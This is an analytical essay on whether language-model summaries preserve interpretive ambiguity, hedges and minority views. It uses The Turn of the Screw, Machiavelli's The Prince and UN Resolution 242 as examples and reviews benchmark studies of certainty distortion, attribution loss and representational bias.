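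The second kind is the most useful for a fair summary. When Flora says at the lake that she sees nobody, she contradicts the governess, and a model can report this without deciding who is right. The third kind would require choosing between readings. A follower of Edmund Wilson might label the governess a madman in Brei and colleagues' sense, while someone who believes in the ghosts would call her reliable. The annotators had to agree on one label for each text, and a third person decided if they couldn't.

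The longest text in the study had 1,050 tokens, and the fiction consisted of snippets. Brei and colleagues suggest testing full stories and books next. Greater length could make the task easier or harder, because a novel gives more evidence about its narrator but scatters it over many chapters.

### Close reading with an answer key

Close reading is the detailed study of how a passage's words and form create its meaning. *KRISTEVA* (Sui, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) tests it with 1,331 multiple-choice questions built from 49 exam essays in an introductory literature course. The questions cover literary devices, their purpose, and the historical or cultural background that helps explain them. GPT-4o extracted points from essays that had earned good grades, and OpenAI's o1-preview wrote plausible wrong answers.

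The 19 models scored between 49.7% and 69.7%, with Microsoft's small model Phi-4 scoring highest. Guessing would get about 25%. Sui and colleagues report that people beat models on 10 of the 11 tasks, but this compares the best of three human readers on each task with the best model. The three readers, all doctoral students in the humanities, averaged 65.6%, below Phi-4. They answered only a sample of the questions, and two of them found the multiple-choice format hard to get used to.

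The most interesting result for disputed readings comes from a task that asked which piece of background mattered most to a passage. Random guessing would score 33%, and the best models scored only 36%. The three human readers scored 0%, 29% and 67%. They answered so few of these questions that the spread could be due to chance, but it could also mean that such questions have no single right answer. The answer key recorded what one student thought most important, and another competent reader could reasonably rank the background differently. Choosing what to keep in a summary requires the same kind of judgment.

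Sui and colleagues accept that literary interpretations can be more or less reasonable but not objectively correct. They made an answer key possible by having the course instructor check that each correct answer could have three less reasonable alternatives. A model taking the test therefore cannot reply that two answers are equally good.

*From annotation to reasoning* (2026) proposes a different kind of benchmark, in which literary scholars help write the tasks and each question has several human answers, with room for further readings. It also points out that a later scene may challenge the interpretation a short passage supports on its own. A reader who had only James's fifth chapter, where Mrs. Grose identifies Quint, would have little reason to doubt that the ghosts are real. The scene at the lake, where Mrs. Grose sees nothing, comes much later.

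### Hedges that still favor one side

Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether models preserve uncertainty outside fiction. For *What Did They Mean?*, they wrote 24 short descriptions of ambiguous social situations. In one, a woman laughs at everything a man says all evening, then leaves without mentioning another meeting. GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash each interpreted all 24 in March 2025. By the researchers' count, only 9 of the 72 responses (12.5%) preserved the uncertainty.

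The published counts are not quite consistent. Gemini gave advice that made sense only under one interpretation in all 24 of its responses, and GPT-4o did so in 23. Claude used cautious language but still favored one interpretation in 22. If those figures are right, at least 69 responses assumed or favored one interpretation, and at most three could have left the question open. Only one person coded the responses, so another coder might have reached different totals, but the main finding that few responses left the question open would probably still hold.

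It is less clear whether the finding applies to summaries. The researchers told each model that it was helping someone interpret a situation, and people who ask for that kind of help usually want advice. One of the two most common ways the models settled the question was by giving advice that presupposed an interpretation, and a summary of a novel doesn't normally give advice. The 29 responses (40%) that gave a single account of what had happened or what someone had meant are more relevant. Some of these built on the user's suspicion, and others replaced it with a different but equally definite explanation.

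In the other common pattern, which Yuan and colleagues found in 63 of the 72 responses, the answer used phrases such as "maybe" or "it seems" but still supported only one conclusion. Gemini, for instance, wrote that there was "a strong possibility" that the laughing woman wanted to meet again. This pattern is a more serious warning for anyone who judges summaries by their wording. A model summarizing James could write that the governess "may" be imagining things and then explain every sighting by her infatuation with her employer, and software that counted hedges would rate the summary as cautious.

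The models also built on the suggested interpretation more often in first-person accounts (13 of 36) than in third-person accounts (7 of 36). Fiction often has first-person narrators, and a tendency to accept the speaker's interpretation would favor the reading of *The Turn of the Screw* in which the ghosts are real. But the speaker in the study was also the user, and models may have learned to agree with users. That tendency would not apply to the governess when a model summarizes the novella, because she is not the user.

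## Do summaries of philosophical and scholarly works keep the doubts and disputes?

Readers may doubt the narrator of a novel, and they sometimes doubt that a philosopher means what he writes. Niccolò Machiavelli's *The Prince*, a short handbook on winning and keeping power, is a famous case. Readers have argued for nearly five centuries about why a man with his history wrote it. Machiavelli served the republic of Florence as an official and diplomat for fourteen years, until the Medici family regained control of the city in 1512 and dismissed him. A few months later they imprisoned and tortured him on suspicion of plotting against them. By the end of 1513 he was at work on *The Prince*, and he eventually dedicated it to one of the Medici. His longer *Discourses on Livy* sets out the principles of republican government.

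### Advice, satire or warning?

The most familiar reading is that Machiavelli was giving sincere advice. He wanted to work in government again, and advice books for rulers were common. Scholars who accept this reading still disagree about the morality of the advice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Niccolò Machiavelli*. Leo Strauss called Machiavelli a "teacher of evil" for recommending cruelty and deceit. Benedetto Croce saw him as a realist who thought ordinary morality had no place in political decisions. In Quentin Skinner's milder reading, Machiavelli wants rulers to act well unless they must act badly.

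Others think the book is a satire. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Niccolò Machiavelli* traces this reading to Alberico Gentili, a sixteenth-century jurist, and names Erica Benner as its most notable recent defender. She argues that Machiavelli presents a shocking moral teaching in order to undermine it. The historian Garrett Mattingly also thought the book a satire, arguing in part that Cesare Borgia, one of its apparent models, was obviously an incompetent failure and that Machiavelli must have known it. Supporters of this reading also point to the biting comedies Machiavelli later wrote. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin replied in a 1971 essay for The New York Review of Books that no work seemed to him to read less like a satire.

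On a third reading, *The Prince* is a warning to people who want to stay free. In *The Social Contract*, Jean-Jacques Rousseau called it "the book of Republicans" because he thought Machiavelli claimed to teach kings but really taught the people. In a footnote, which the Standard Ebooks edition includes, Rousseau adds that Machiavelli was a good citizen whose ties to the Medici forced him to hide his love of liberty. Mary Dietz proposed that the book was a trap, and that its advice, such as arming the people, would ruin any prince who followed it.

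A weakness of Rousseau's argument is that almost nothing in the book can count against it if sincere-looking advice is just a good disguise. The Florentines who had the most reason to notice a warning also seem to have missed it. Berlin reports that the republicans who briefly won the city back thought Machiavelli was a toady who had tried to flatter the Medici.

Berlin counted more than twenty leading theories of what Machiavelli's political works mean, and he found the number surprising because the prose is so clear. A short summary couldn't cover them all, but it could avoid ruling out most of them.

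### What "Machiavelli argues that rulers should" takes for granted

Suppose a model writes, "Machiavelli argues that rulers should break their word when keeping it would harm them." This sentence would pass an ordinary faithfulness check because the text of *The Prince* supports it. One chapter title refers to "the way in which princes should keep faith", and the dedication offers the book to Lorenzo de' Medici.

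But the word "argues" implies that Machiavelli was sincere, which scholars dispute. Benner and Rousseau agree that the advice is in the book but deny that he was recommending it. Naming the speaker helps to keep the question open in a summary of *The Turn of the Screw*, but here it closes the question, because the speaker is the author and the dispute is about what he meant. A safer sentence would be: "*The Prince* contains advice to rulers to break their word when keeping it would harm them, though scholars disagree about whether Machiavelli meant it sincerely."

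The word "should" causes a second problem, because even readers who accept that Machiavelli was sincere disagree about what he meant by it. Ernst Cassirer saw him as a kind of technician who described what works and was not concerned with who used it, so that "should" means only "must, in order to keep power". Berlin thought that Machiavelli was rejecting Christian morality in favor of an older, pagan one, in which people's highest duties are to their community, and this would make "should" a moral word. A summary that just says "should" gives a newcomer no sign of this disagreement.

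Human experts write such sentences too. In its section on *The Prince*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Machiavelli states without attribution that for him "there is no moral basis" for telling legitimate power from illegitimate. The rival readings come two sections later, so someone who reads the whole entry will learn about the dispute, but software that cuts it into chunks could give a model the first passage without the second. The same section says Machiavelli concludes that fear is "always preferable" to affection. In *The Prince* itself, he writes that a ruler should want both, and that fear is safer if he has to do without one.

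The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry handles a similar problem better. Its author treats *The Prince* and the *Discourses* as parts of one philosophy "for the sake of presentation" and tells readers that other interpreters would not do so.

### Looking for a direct test

Published tests of how models summarize philosophical books are hard to find. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a survey of how researchers use language models, describes work on imitating philosophers such as Daniel Dennett, interpreting religious texts, and teaching, but none of that work tests summaries. *LLMs4All* (2025), another survey, lists a study by Celli and Spathulas that reports that models agree with each other more than people do when interpreting history, which would be a bad sign on questions that divide historians.

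Simons, Zichert and Wüthrich (2025), in *Large Language Models for History, Philosophy, and Sociology of Science*, warn that a model's fluent answers can leave out uncertainty, and that models trained mainly on recent writing may flatten the vocabulary of older texts. Machiavelli's central term, *virtù*, would be at risk, since translators use "virtue", "skill" and "excellence" for it and scholars dispute how close it comes to moral virtue. Simons and colleagues want their field to build its own benchmarks. For now, the closest measurements come from science, medicine and news.

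### Conclusions broader than the evidence

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries by ten models. The sources were 200 abstracts from scientific and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. The researchers checked each source and each summary for three kinds of broad conclusion:

- a statement about a whole category that doesn't say how many of its members it covers, such as "parental warmth is protective";
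- a result in the present tense, which suggests that it holds beyond the people studied;
- a recommendation to act, as opposed to a description of what happened.

The study counted a summary as wrong if it had a broad conclusion and its source did not. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. The models' summaries of all 100 had many more, and for most models the number rose when the prompt told them not to introduce any inaccuracies.

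| Model | Summaries with a broad conclusion, plain request | Same, when told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Across models, asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test that explanation. Claude was the exception, with none of its three models differing significantly from the original abstracts, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet still reached 40% with the plain request.

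The researchers also compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries that medical experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts did not generalize significantly more than the articles did. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. Claude wasn't part of this comparison, and all the models are now old. Press officers or journalists might also have done worse than the experts.

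The third kind of broad conclusion is the closest to the problem with Machiavelli. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned one abstract's statement that the results supported using the Mediterranean diet for certain patients into a statement that the diet "should be considered". A summary of *The Prince* makes a similar jump if it turns an account of how princes keep power into a recommendation. Such jumps were rare, though. Among the four older models, they occurred in no more than 5% of the summaries of abstracts.

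The test for present tense doesn't carry over to philosophy, because writers conventionally use the present tense even for the arguments of dead philosophers, as in "Machiavelli argues".

### From "may" to "is"

An author's doubts can disappear even if a summary doesn't broaden any conclusion. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, studied what they call *certainty distortion*, a change in how certain a text sounds after a model rewrites it in a way that should preserve its meaning. If c is the certainty that a text expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1, the change is

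δ = c(rewritten text) − c(original text).

A positive δ means the model made the text sound more certain. The rate of certainty distortion is the share of texts for which δ is not zero.

Because c can't be observed directly in a text, the team had GPT-5.4 mini compare each pair of texts twice, once in each order, without telling it which was the original. They checked the model's judgments against ratings from 129 people on a sample of 240 pairs. The raters agreed only weakly (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25), but the model's judgments matched their average opinion better than a typical individual's did.

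Five models rewrote 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. Depending on the model, they changed the certainty of 38% to 64% of the scientific findings when paraphrasing them, and 44% to 75% when rewriting them as newspaper copy. Human journalists changed the certainty of 24% of the same findings, although they worked under different conditions. The models' rates for radiology were lower, at 13% to 38%.

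Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 8B raised the certainty of scientific findings 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, while GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 did each about equally often. Tentative findings were the most likely to be made more certain, and every model except GPT-5.4 nano did this to at least half of them.

Belem and colleagues then tested whole documents instead of single sentences, including a task in which models summarized academic abstracts. The models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims that could be matched to the source, a lower rate than for single sentences, but they raised certainty 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. These figures are the most relevant to summaries, but the team had not checked this version of its judge against human ratings.

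Larger models did not consistently do better. On the newspaper task, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of findings, compared with 75% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but the full GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5.4 nano. Adding an instruction to preserve certainty, alongside two other warnings, made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common, but about 40% of the rewritten sentences still sounded more or less certain than the originals.

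The two studies conflict on the effect of temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at the lowest temperature than at a typical one, whereas Belem and colleagues found more certainty distortion at the lowest temperature. They measured different things with different models, so both results could be right, but users can't rely on that setting to preserve an author's hedges.

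Rewriting a text several times can remove more of its doubts than rewriting it once. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences, it made 20% of them more certain after one round and 40% after five. Software that summarizes a book in chunks and then merges the summaries also passes text through a model repeatedly. But with scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round, so it is unclear whether each merge would remove more of a book's doubts.

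### Losing track of who said it

*What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* (Park, Yang and Vaniushkina, 2026) examines whether language models lose attribution when they rewrite news. GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 summarized about 2,000 articles at roughly half the original length, and also retold them as stories from the viewpoint of an assigned narrator.

The researchers call one type of error *claim laundering*. The claim survives, but the words that say whose claim it is do not, as when "police said" disappears and the rest of the sentence stands as fact. They looked for it in two ways:

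1. The two models that had not written a given summary each compared it with the article. They decided whether an attributed claim had become plain fact and quoted the passages that showed it.
2. A separate program counted phrases that signal attribution, using grammar and fixed patterns, with no model making a judgment.

The three judges found claim laundering in 44.9% of summaries on average, but they disagreed widely, with a standard deviation of 24.5 percentage points across judges. The count of attribution phrases also suggested that attributions were lost, but it can't show which claims lost their source or whether the loss mattered.

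The true rate of harmful cases is probably lower than 45%. Park and colleagues describe a problem with contested claims, but they told the judges to flag any claim that had lost its attribution. A summary that drops "police said" from a sentence about a closed road would count, although it would not mislead any reader.

### From research papers to philosophy

These researchers tested short texts whose authors, as far as anyone knows, meant what they wrote. None tested philosophical books. Their findings apply most directly to writing *about* philosophers, which contains the views of at least two people. For example, suppose a source says, "Skinner argues that Machiavelli wants rulers to act well when they can." If a summary drops the first three words, it presents Skinner's interpretation as Machiavelli's view. The shortened sentence still reads well, and a checker would find every word of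 it in the source.

Scholars also leave out each other's hedges. The seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza wrote that Machiavelli "perhaps wished to show" how wary a free people should be of entrusting everything to one man. Berlin, in his survey of interpretations, describes Spinoza as "particularly clear" that *The Prince* was a warning. Berlin may have meant only that Spinoza expressed the idea clearly, but his readers wouldn't guess that Spinoza was unsure. A model could summarize Berlin's essay accurately and still make Spinoza sound more certain than he did in his own writing.

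Lost hedges explain much less when a model summarizes *The Prince* itself. The main dispute is whether Machiavelli meant the book seriously, and he never expresses doubt about that in the text. A model could keep every "may" and "perhaps" in the book and still write "Machiavelli argues", as if his sincerity were undisputed. To avoid that, it would have to use outside knowledge of the dispute.

In David Hume's philosophical work *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, three characters argue about what people can know of God, and scholars disagree about which of them, if any, speaks for Hume. A summary that replaces "Philo argues" with "Hume argues" presents one side of that dispute as fact. This error is similar to claim laundering, so the news results give some reason to look for it in summaries of philosophical dialogues.

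Models can also add doubt that an author didn't have. Belem and colleagues found that most of the models they tested lowered the certainty of 20% to 50% of the most confident scientific findings. Machiavelli wrote that men are in general "ungrateful, disloyal, insincere and deceitful". A model that softened this to "people can be ungrateful" would make him sound more moderate than he was, and make the text seem to support Skinner's reading more than it does.

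Philosophers who have used language models complain more that the models are too cautious than that they are too certain. Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 professional philosophers in the United States for *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*. The philosophers found the models of the time too neutral and detached to be much help, and one called them "cowardly". But the interviews were about using a model as a partner in thinking, not about summarizing books. A model that won't say whether it is ever right for a ruler to lie may still report that Machiavelli thought so, without mentioning any doubt about how to read him.

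## Whose views survive when models summarize policy documents and public debate?

Diplomats sometimes want a text to support more than one reading. *Constructive ambiguity*, a term usually credited to the American diplomat Henry Kissinger, is the deliberate use of ambiguous wording on a sensitive point so that opponents can agree on a document. Each government can tell its public that the text supports its position, and the parties put off the hardest question. The tactic can backfire if the argument returns later in a worse form. But as long as the agreement stands, the ambiguity is part of it, so a summary that removes the ambiguity misrepresents what the parties agreed to.

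### "From territories occupied"

In the Six-Day War of June 1967, Israel captured Sinai and Gaza from Egypt, the West Bank and East Jerusalem from Jordan, and the Golan Heights from Syria. That November, all 15 members of the UN Security Council voted for *Resolution 242* (1967), which names two principles that a just and lasting peace should include. One is "withdrawal of Israel armed forces from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The other is an end to the state of war and respect for every state's right to live "within secure and recognized boundaries".

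The withdrawal clause says neither "the territories" nor "all territories". The legal scholar Michael Lynk has distinguished three readings:

- The missing word is a loophole that allows Israel to keep some of the land.
- The wording allows small changes to the old lines that benefit both sides, but Israel may not annex land on its own authority.
- Vague wording can't create an exception to the rule against acquiring territory by war, which the preamble also states, so no settlement imposed by force is valid.

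The equally official French version makes the dispute harder to resolve. Fanack's *UNSC Resolution 242 November 22 1967*, an annotated copy of the resolution, gives the French phrase as "des territoires occupés", which most naturally means "from *the* occupied territories". The editor adds in a note that Israel takes the clause to mean "not all territory" and that almost all other UN members take it to mean all, but leaves out the middle position. Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state at the time, later wrote that his government wanted the phrase "left a little vague" so that negotiators could straighten out the border, but never contemplated granting Israel significant territory.

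When they voted, the governments knew they disagreed. In the verbatim record of the meeting, the UN Security Council's *Mideast situation* (1967), India's delegate says he understands the draft to require withdrawal from "all the territories–I repeat, all the territories". He lists them, though he accepts that the parties might agree on mutual adjustments. Lord Caradon, the draft's British sponsor, then tells the Council that only the resolution will bind its members and that "we regard its wording as clear". In the next sentence he grants that all the members have their own interpretations. Syria's delegate, who had no vote, rejects the draft, partly because he finds its call for withdrawal vague. He quotes a news report that Israelis "could live" with it.

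### What a summary can do to the clause

A model could settle the reading of this clause with very small changes. Consider three summaries:

- The resolution calls on Israel to withdraw from the territories it occupied in 1967.
- The resolution calls on Israel to withdraw from some of the territories it occupied in 1967.
- The resolution calls on Israel to withdraw from occupied territories in exchange for peace.

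The first is the most likely to happen by accident, because "the territories" is smoother English than "territories". A claim-by-claim check would probably pass it, since the source contains every important word. The second is less likely to go unnoticed because "some" is a visible addition. The third leaves the extent of the withdrawal open but favors one side's view of its timing. "Land for peace" is a familiar label for the resolution, but some governments hold that Israel must withdraw whether or not its neighbors make peace first. The resolution states that both principles should apply but does not specify which comes first.

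What a summary leaves out can also bias it. The preamble's phrase "the inadmissibility of the acquisition of territory by war" is the best textual support for a full withdrawal, and "secure and recognized boundaries" is the best support for a partial one. A short summary that keeps only one of these phrases favors one side, even if it quotes the withdrawal clause exactly.

Summaries in other languages raise another difficulty. A French summarizer has to choose between "des" and "de", and Russian has no articles, so a Russian summary can't reproduce the difference. The German translator of the UN Security Council resolution handled this with a footnote giving the English and French phrases side by side.

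The disputed wording in the resolution is only a few words long, so a model can quote it, whereas a summary of *The Turn of the Screw* has to convey a dispute that runs through the whole book. The resolution fits on a page, but similar clauses appear in long treaties and laws, where there is more reason to paraphrase to keep a summary short. A mistake would matter most to people who rely on the summary instead of the text, or who ask a model what the text means, as some judges have done with legal terms.

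None of the studies described below tests a clause like this one. Liu and colleagues compared human and model summaries of European Union laws but did not score such wording separately.

### Disputed words and missing speakers

When a document records many people's views, as a transcript of a parliamentary debate does, a summary can be unfaithful even if every speaker was clear. The summary has no room for everyone, and a model can leave people out or attribute views to them that they didn't express. Researchers call the systematic omission of a group *inclusion bias* and the systematic misreporting of a group's views *hallucination bias*.

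The 1967 meeting shows how the two problems can combine. If a summary quoted the withdrawal clause exactly and reported the unanimous vote, but left out the speech by India's delegate, a newcomer would assume that 15 governments had agreed on how far Israel should withdraw. The omission would make the clause seem as settled as if the summary had added the word "the" to it.

### Who gets left out of a parliamentary summary?

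Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, tested five models on 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches. They chose old debates because the Parliament later stopped publishing official translations of its transcripts. The models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two small open models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3.

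Ordinary measures of summary quality can miss a serious error about who said what. To show this, the team invented a debate in which John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls that a waste of money, and Ringo prefers pastries. BERTScore, which measures how close two texts are in meaning, gave 0.72 to a summary that swapped John's and Paul's opinions and only 0.62 to an accurate paraphrase. The team therefore scored each speaker separately:

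1. A model summarizes the whole debate.
2. A second model reads only the summary and extracts the issues, positions, arguments and proposals that it attributes to a given speaker.
3. BERTScore compares the extract with what that speaker originally said.

With this method, the swapped summary's score fell to 0.50 and the paraphrase scored 0.56. The order is right, but the gap is narrow, so small differences in these scores mean little. Step 2 seems reliable, since three experts checked extracts for 30 speakers and judged 96% of the extracts accurate.

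The largest bias depended on when people spoke. The Claude models represented early speakers best, while Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favored the last speakers and left out many of those in the middle. The team's published regression implies that Claude Sonnet 4 scored about 0.46 for the first speaker in a debate and 0.18 for a speaker halfway through. For GPT-5, the figures are about 0.50 and 0.42, so a newer or stronger model may largely avoid this problem.

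Telling the models to "give equal attention to all speakers" had no significant effect on this bias. It worked better to have the model summarize each speech under four fixed headings (issues, positions, arguments and proposals), combine the summaries under each heading separately, and then merge the four results. The summaries became fairer partly because early speakers lost some of their advantage. For Claude Sonnet 4, the implied score fell from 0.46 to 0.38 for the first speaker and rose from 0.18 to 0.26 for a speaker halfway through.

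Speakers of less widely used languages also fared worse, even when the models worked from the Parliament's own English translations. The translations may have lost some meaning, because the Parliament often translates through an intermediate language. The similarity measure may also work less well for those languages, so it is hard to say how much of the gap the summarizing models caused.

The Claude models represented left-of-center parties better than others, which is the result most relevant to political fairness. Phi-4 did the same once the new procedure gave speakers in the middle of a debate a real chance of appearing in the summaries. The advantage arose mainly because the summaries included more of what left-of-center members said. The models did not clearly misreport their opponents more often. Political preference in the models may explain the advantage, but so may differences in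 the speeches, since some parties may have made more concrete proposals, which are easier to summarize. The study controls for speaking order but not for how concrete the speeches were.

### Minority opinions in public consultations

Governments also ask the public for written opinions, and a summary of thousands of them can easily reflect only the majority's views. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 3,000 opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. Five models wrote 750 summaries. New participants each wrote an opinion on the question and rated a summary, including how well it represented that opinion, which produced 4,500 sets of ratings.

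General-purpose models predicted these ratings poorly, with correlations of at most 0.4. The researchers therefore trained a small model on the human ratings, raising the correlation to about 0.48, and used it to score summaries by 18 models from 0 to 1.

To study minority opinions, the researchers collected 1,000 new responses to each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI is changing people's lives. They asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans and counted those who said yes as the minority. Every model's summaries represented the minority less well than other participants. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. A gap of 0.08 is substantial because the best and worst models differed by only 0.05 to 0.10 on this measure.

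The researchers also used software to find opinions that were unusual in content, whatever their authors thought of them. The average gaps were 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Random groups of the same size had gaps of only 0.001 or 0.002, so group size can't explain the result. However, the judge may be worse at recognizing unusual opinions in a summary than common ones.

The two methods picked out almost entirely different people, which matters for judging how serious the gaps are. The software flagged one opinion from a person who uses AI to help ferment kombucha, a detail that a summary of 1,000 opinions doesn't need to include. Leaving out people who describe their own views as unusual would be more worrying, because they often expressed uncertainty. One wrote that it was unclear whether tariffs would do good or harm without more data. A summary that omits such responses makes the public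 seem more decided than it is, much as changing "may" to "is" in a summary of a scientific article makes a finding seem more certain.

### The same stance under different themes

A summary can represent both supporters and opponents of a proposal and still mislead readers about their reasons. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) used 1,260 public comments on a proposed US rule about which foods stores must stock to accept SNAP benefits, government aid for buying food. They asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium whether each comment supported or opposed the rule and what its main argument was, in a word or two. They did this with five versions of the prompt.

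The models classified stance well, with an average accuracy of 91% to 96% across this test and a second one, measured against 150 comments that people had labeled. But they organized the arguments very differently. GPT-5.4 and Gemini used more than 230 themes on average, while Llama used 162 and Mistral 137. The team grouped labels that meant the same thing and compared each model's most frequent choice for each comment. All four models agreed on the theme of 18 comments, or 1.4%.

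That figure overstates the disagreement, because models that can invent any short label will often describe the same argument at different levels of detail. In the second test, the team gave the models 17 categories that experts had developed for the same comments.

| How the four models compared | Own labels | Experts' 17 categories |
|---|---|---|
| All agreed on the theme | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| Split between two themes | 13.9% | 49.0% |
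| Chose three or four themes | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| Disagreed about support or opposition | 6.3% | 8.7% |

Even with fixed categories, the models disagreed about the theme of most comments. Their accuracy on themes ranged from 41% for Mistral to 70% for Gemini, although the answer key included only one reading of each comment.

The theme a model assigns to a comment could affect how officials respond to it. One convenience store worker objected that the rule would force stores to display a set number of each product and that perishable food would spoil. GPT-5.4 labeled this "small store burden", Gemini chose "inventory waste", and Llama and Mistral both chose "small business impact". All three labels are defensible, but an official who reads about waste might relax the rule for perishable food, while one who reads about small businesses might exempt small stores.

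Najera and colleagues argue that the expert categories suppressed disagreement without resolving it. They are right that agreement on a fixed list doesn't prove that a comment has one main point. But some of the disagreement comes from asking for one theme when a comment contains several arguments. If the models could assign more than one category, two models that each identified both the waste and the burden on small stores would no longer seem to disagree.

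In a smaller test, a human annotator labeled 40 of the comments, then saw the models' labels and could revise their own. The annotator changed 21 labels, and nine of the new ones expressed ideas that no model had suggested in the first round. A test with one annotator is weak evidence about people in general, but it suggests that showing a reader several models' labels can prompt new interpretations, whereas a single model's list may look complete.

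These choices already affect government work. In 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services piloted language models to analyze public comments, with people reviewing the results. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least seven federal agencies use AI tools to help analyze comments. The study covers 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026 and shows whose views would be lost if a summary dropped a theme. Industry groups wrote mainly about economic costs (63%), law firms wrote mainly about legal authority (67%), and labor unions wrote most often about safety (39%). A summary that merged safety into a general theme of "costs and burdens" would lose much of what the unions said, even if it counted every union as opposed.

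The wording of a comment can matter too, and an official who sees only a theme label can't borrow it. Spangher and colleagues matched comments to provisions that agencies had added to final rules, and judged that the agency had taken wording directly from the comment in 26% of cases.

The same study also had models write their own comments on 558 proposed rules. When a model's point addressed the same matter as a real comment, most models agreed most often with government commenters and least often with labor unions. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rates were 47% and 26%. GPT-5 mini opposed a proposal outright in 5% of its claims, compared with 30% of people's claims. These results don't show that summaries favor governments over unions, because a model that summarizes is given the positions and doesn't have to choose one. But they are a reason to check whether models keep outright opposition when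 they summarize comments.

### Framing in news summaries

A model's choice of words can also make the same facts look different. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, examined 15,499 one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles by 27 systems, most of them now old. They counted a summary as framed if it presented the news through a recognizable interpretation, for example by assigning blame, using loaded words or stressing one aspect. In one example, a person wrote that some burgers and sausages sold in South Africa were made from donkey, goat or water buffalo, according to a study. A system wrote instead that the country had been hit by "a growing scandal".

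Three GPT models voted on whether each summary was framed. Experts labeled 320 of the summaries as a check, and their agreement with the vote was fairly good (kappa of 0.62). The experts found framing in 77.8% of the summaries that the models had called framed and in 16.3% of those they had called unframed. The researchers used these rates to correct their estimates. For example, if the models call 60 of 100 summaries framed, the corrected rate is

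(60 × 0.778 + 40 × 0.163) / 100 ≈ 53%.

By this measure, people framed about 53% of their summaries of political news and 31% of those about health and science. Larger models such as GPT-4, Claude and LLaMA often framed more than people did, and nearly all of them did so in political news. Several small models framed less than people, but often because their summaries were too poor to convey any interpretation. Models given extra training on BBC summaries also framed less than the versions without it, which suggests that heavy framing is partly a matter of style that training can change.

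The labels describe only the summary, so they don't show whether a frame came from the model or the source. If a BBC article described a growing scandal, a summary that repeated the phrase would be labeled as framed, though it was arguably faithful. The yes-or-no labels also don't record which side a frame favors. The study is therefore good evidence that many models wrote more interpretive sentences than people did, but weaker evidence that the models added the interpretations themselves.

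### Toward the center, or away from it?

Two studies examined the political direction of the shift and seem to contradict each other. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, concluded that models pull political news toward the center, while Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, concluded that models underrepresent the center. The two teams used different tasks and measures.

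| | Kennedy and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One article | Several articles about the same event |
| Summary | About 100 tokens | 100 to 512 tokens |
| Models | Nine, both commercial and open | 13 open models |
| Judge | Gemini 3 Pro, which gave each summary one label | A small classifier trained to recognize political leanings |
| Main result | When a summary's label was wrong, it was usually "center" | The center's share was 4% to 22%, where an even split would be 33% |

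One model, Llama 3.1 8B, took part in both studies, so the choice of models is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Shortening one article and merging several could produce opposite results. A model that shortens a single left-wing article may keep the events and drop the angry adjectives, which makes the article seem more moderate. When a model merges a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing article, the centrist one may contribute mostly facts that all three share, so the most distinctive sentences in the summary would come from claims made only by the left-wing or right-wing article.

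The scoring method could also reverse the result for the same text. A summary of a labor bill might read, "Supporters say the bill will protect workers from greedy employers. Opponents say it will destroy jobs and punish success." A judge that labels the summary as a whole would probably choose "center", because the two sides balance. A classifier that labels each sentence, as Huang and colleagues do for one of their measures, would probably find one left-wing sentence, one right-wing sentence and no centrist ones.

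Both judges also need to be checked against the original articles. Kennedy and colleagues found that some models, including Gemini 3 Pro, label articles "center" too often. Gemini's published kappa for that task, 0.205, corresponds to an accuracy of about 47%, because the three labels were equally common. When commercial models were told to summarize faithfully, Gemini's label for the summary matched the source article's label 41% to 44% of the time. It was therefore only slightly worse at recognizing the leaning of a summary than that of a full article. The two figures come from different samples, but they suggest that much of the apparent shift toward the center came from the judge.

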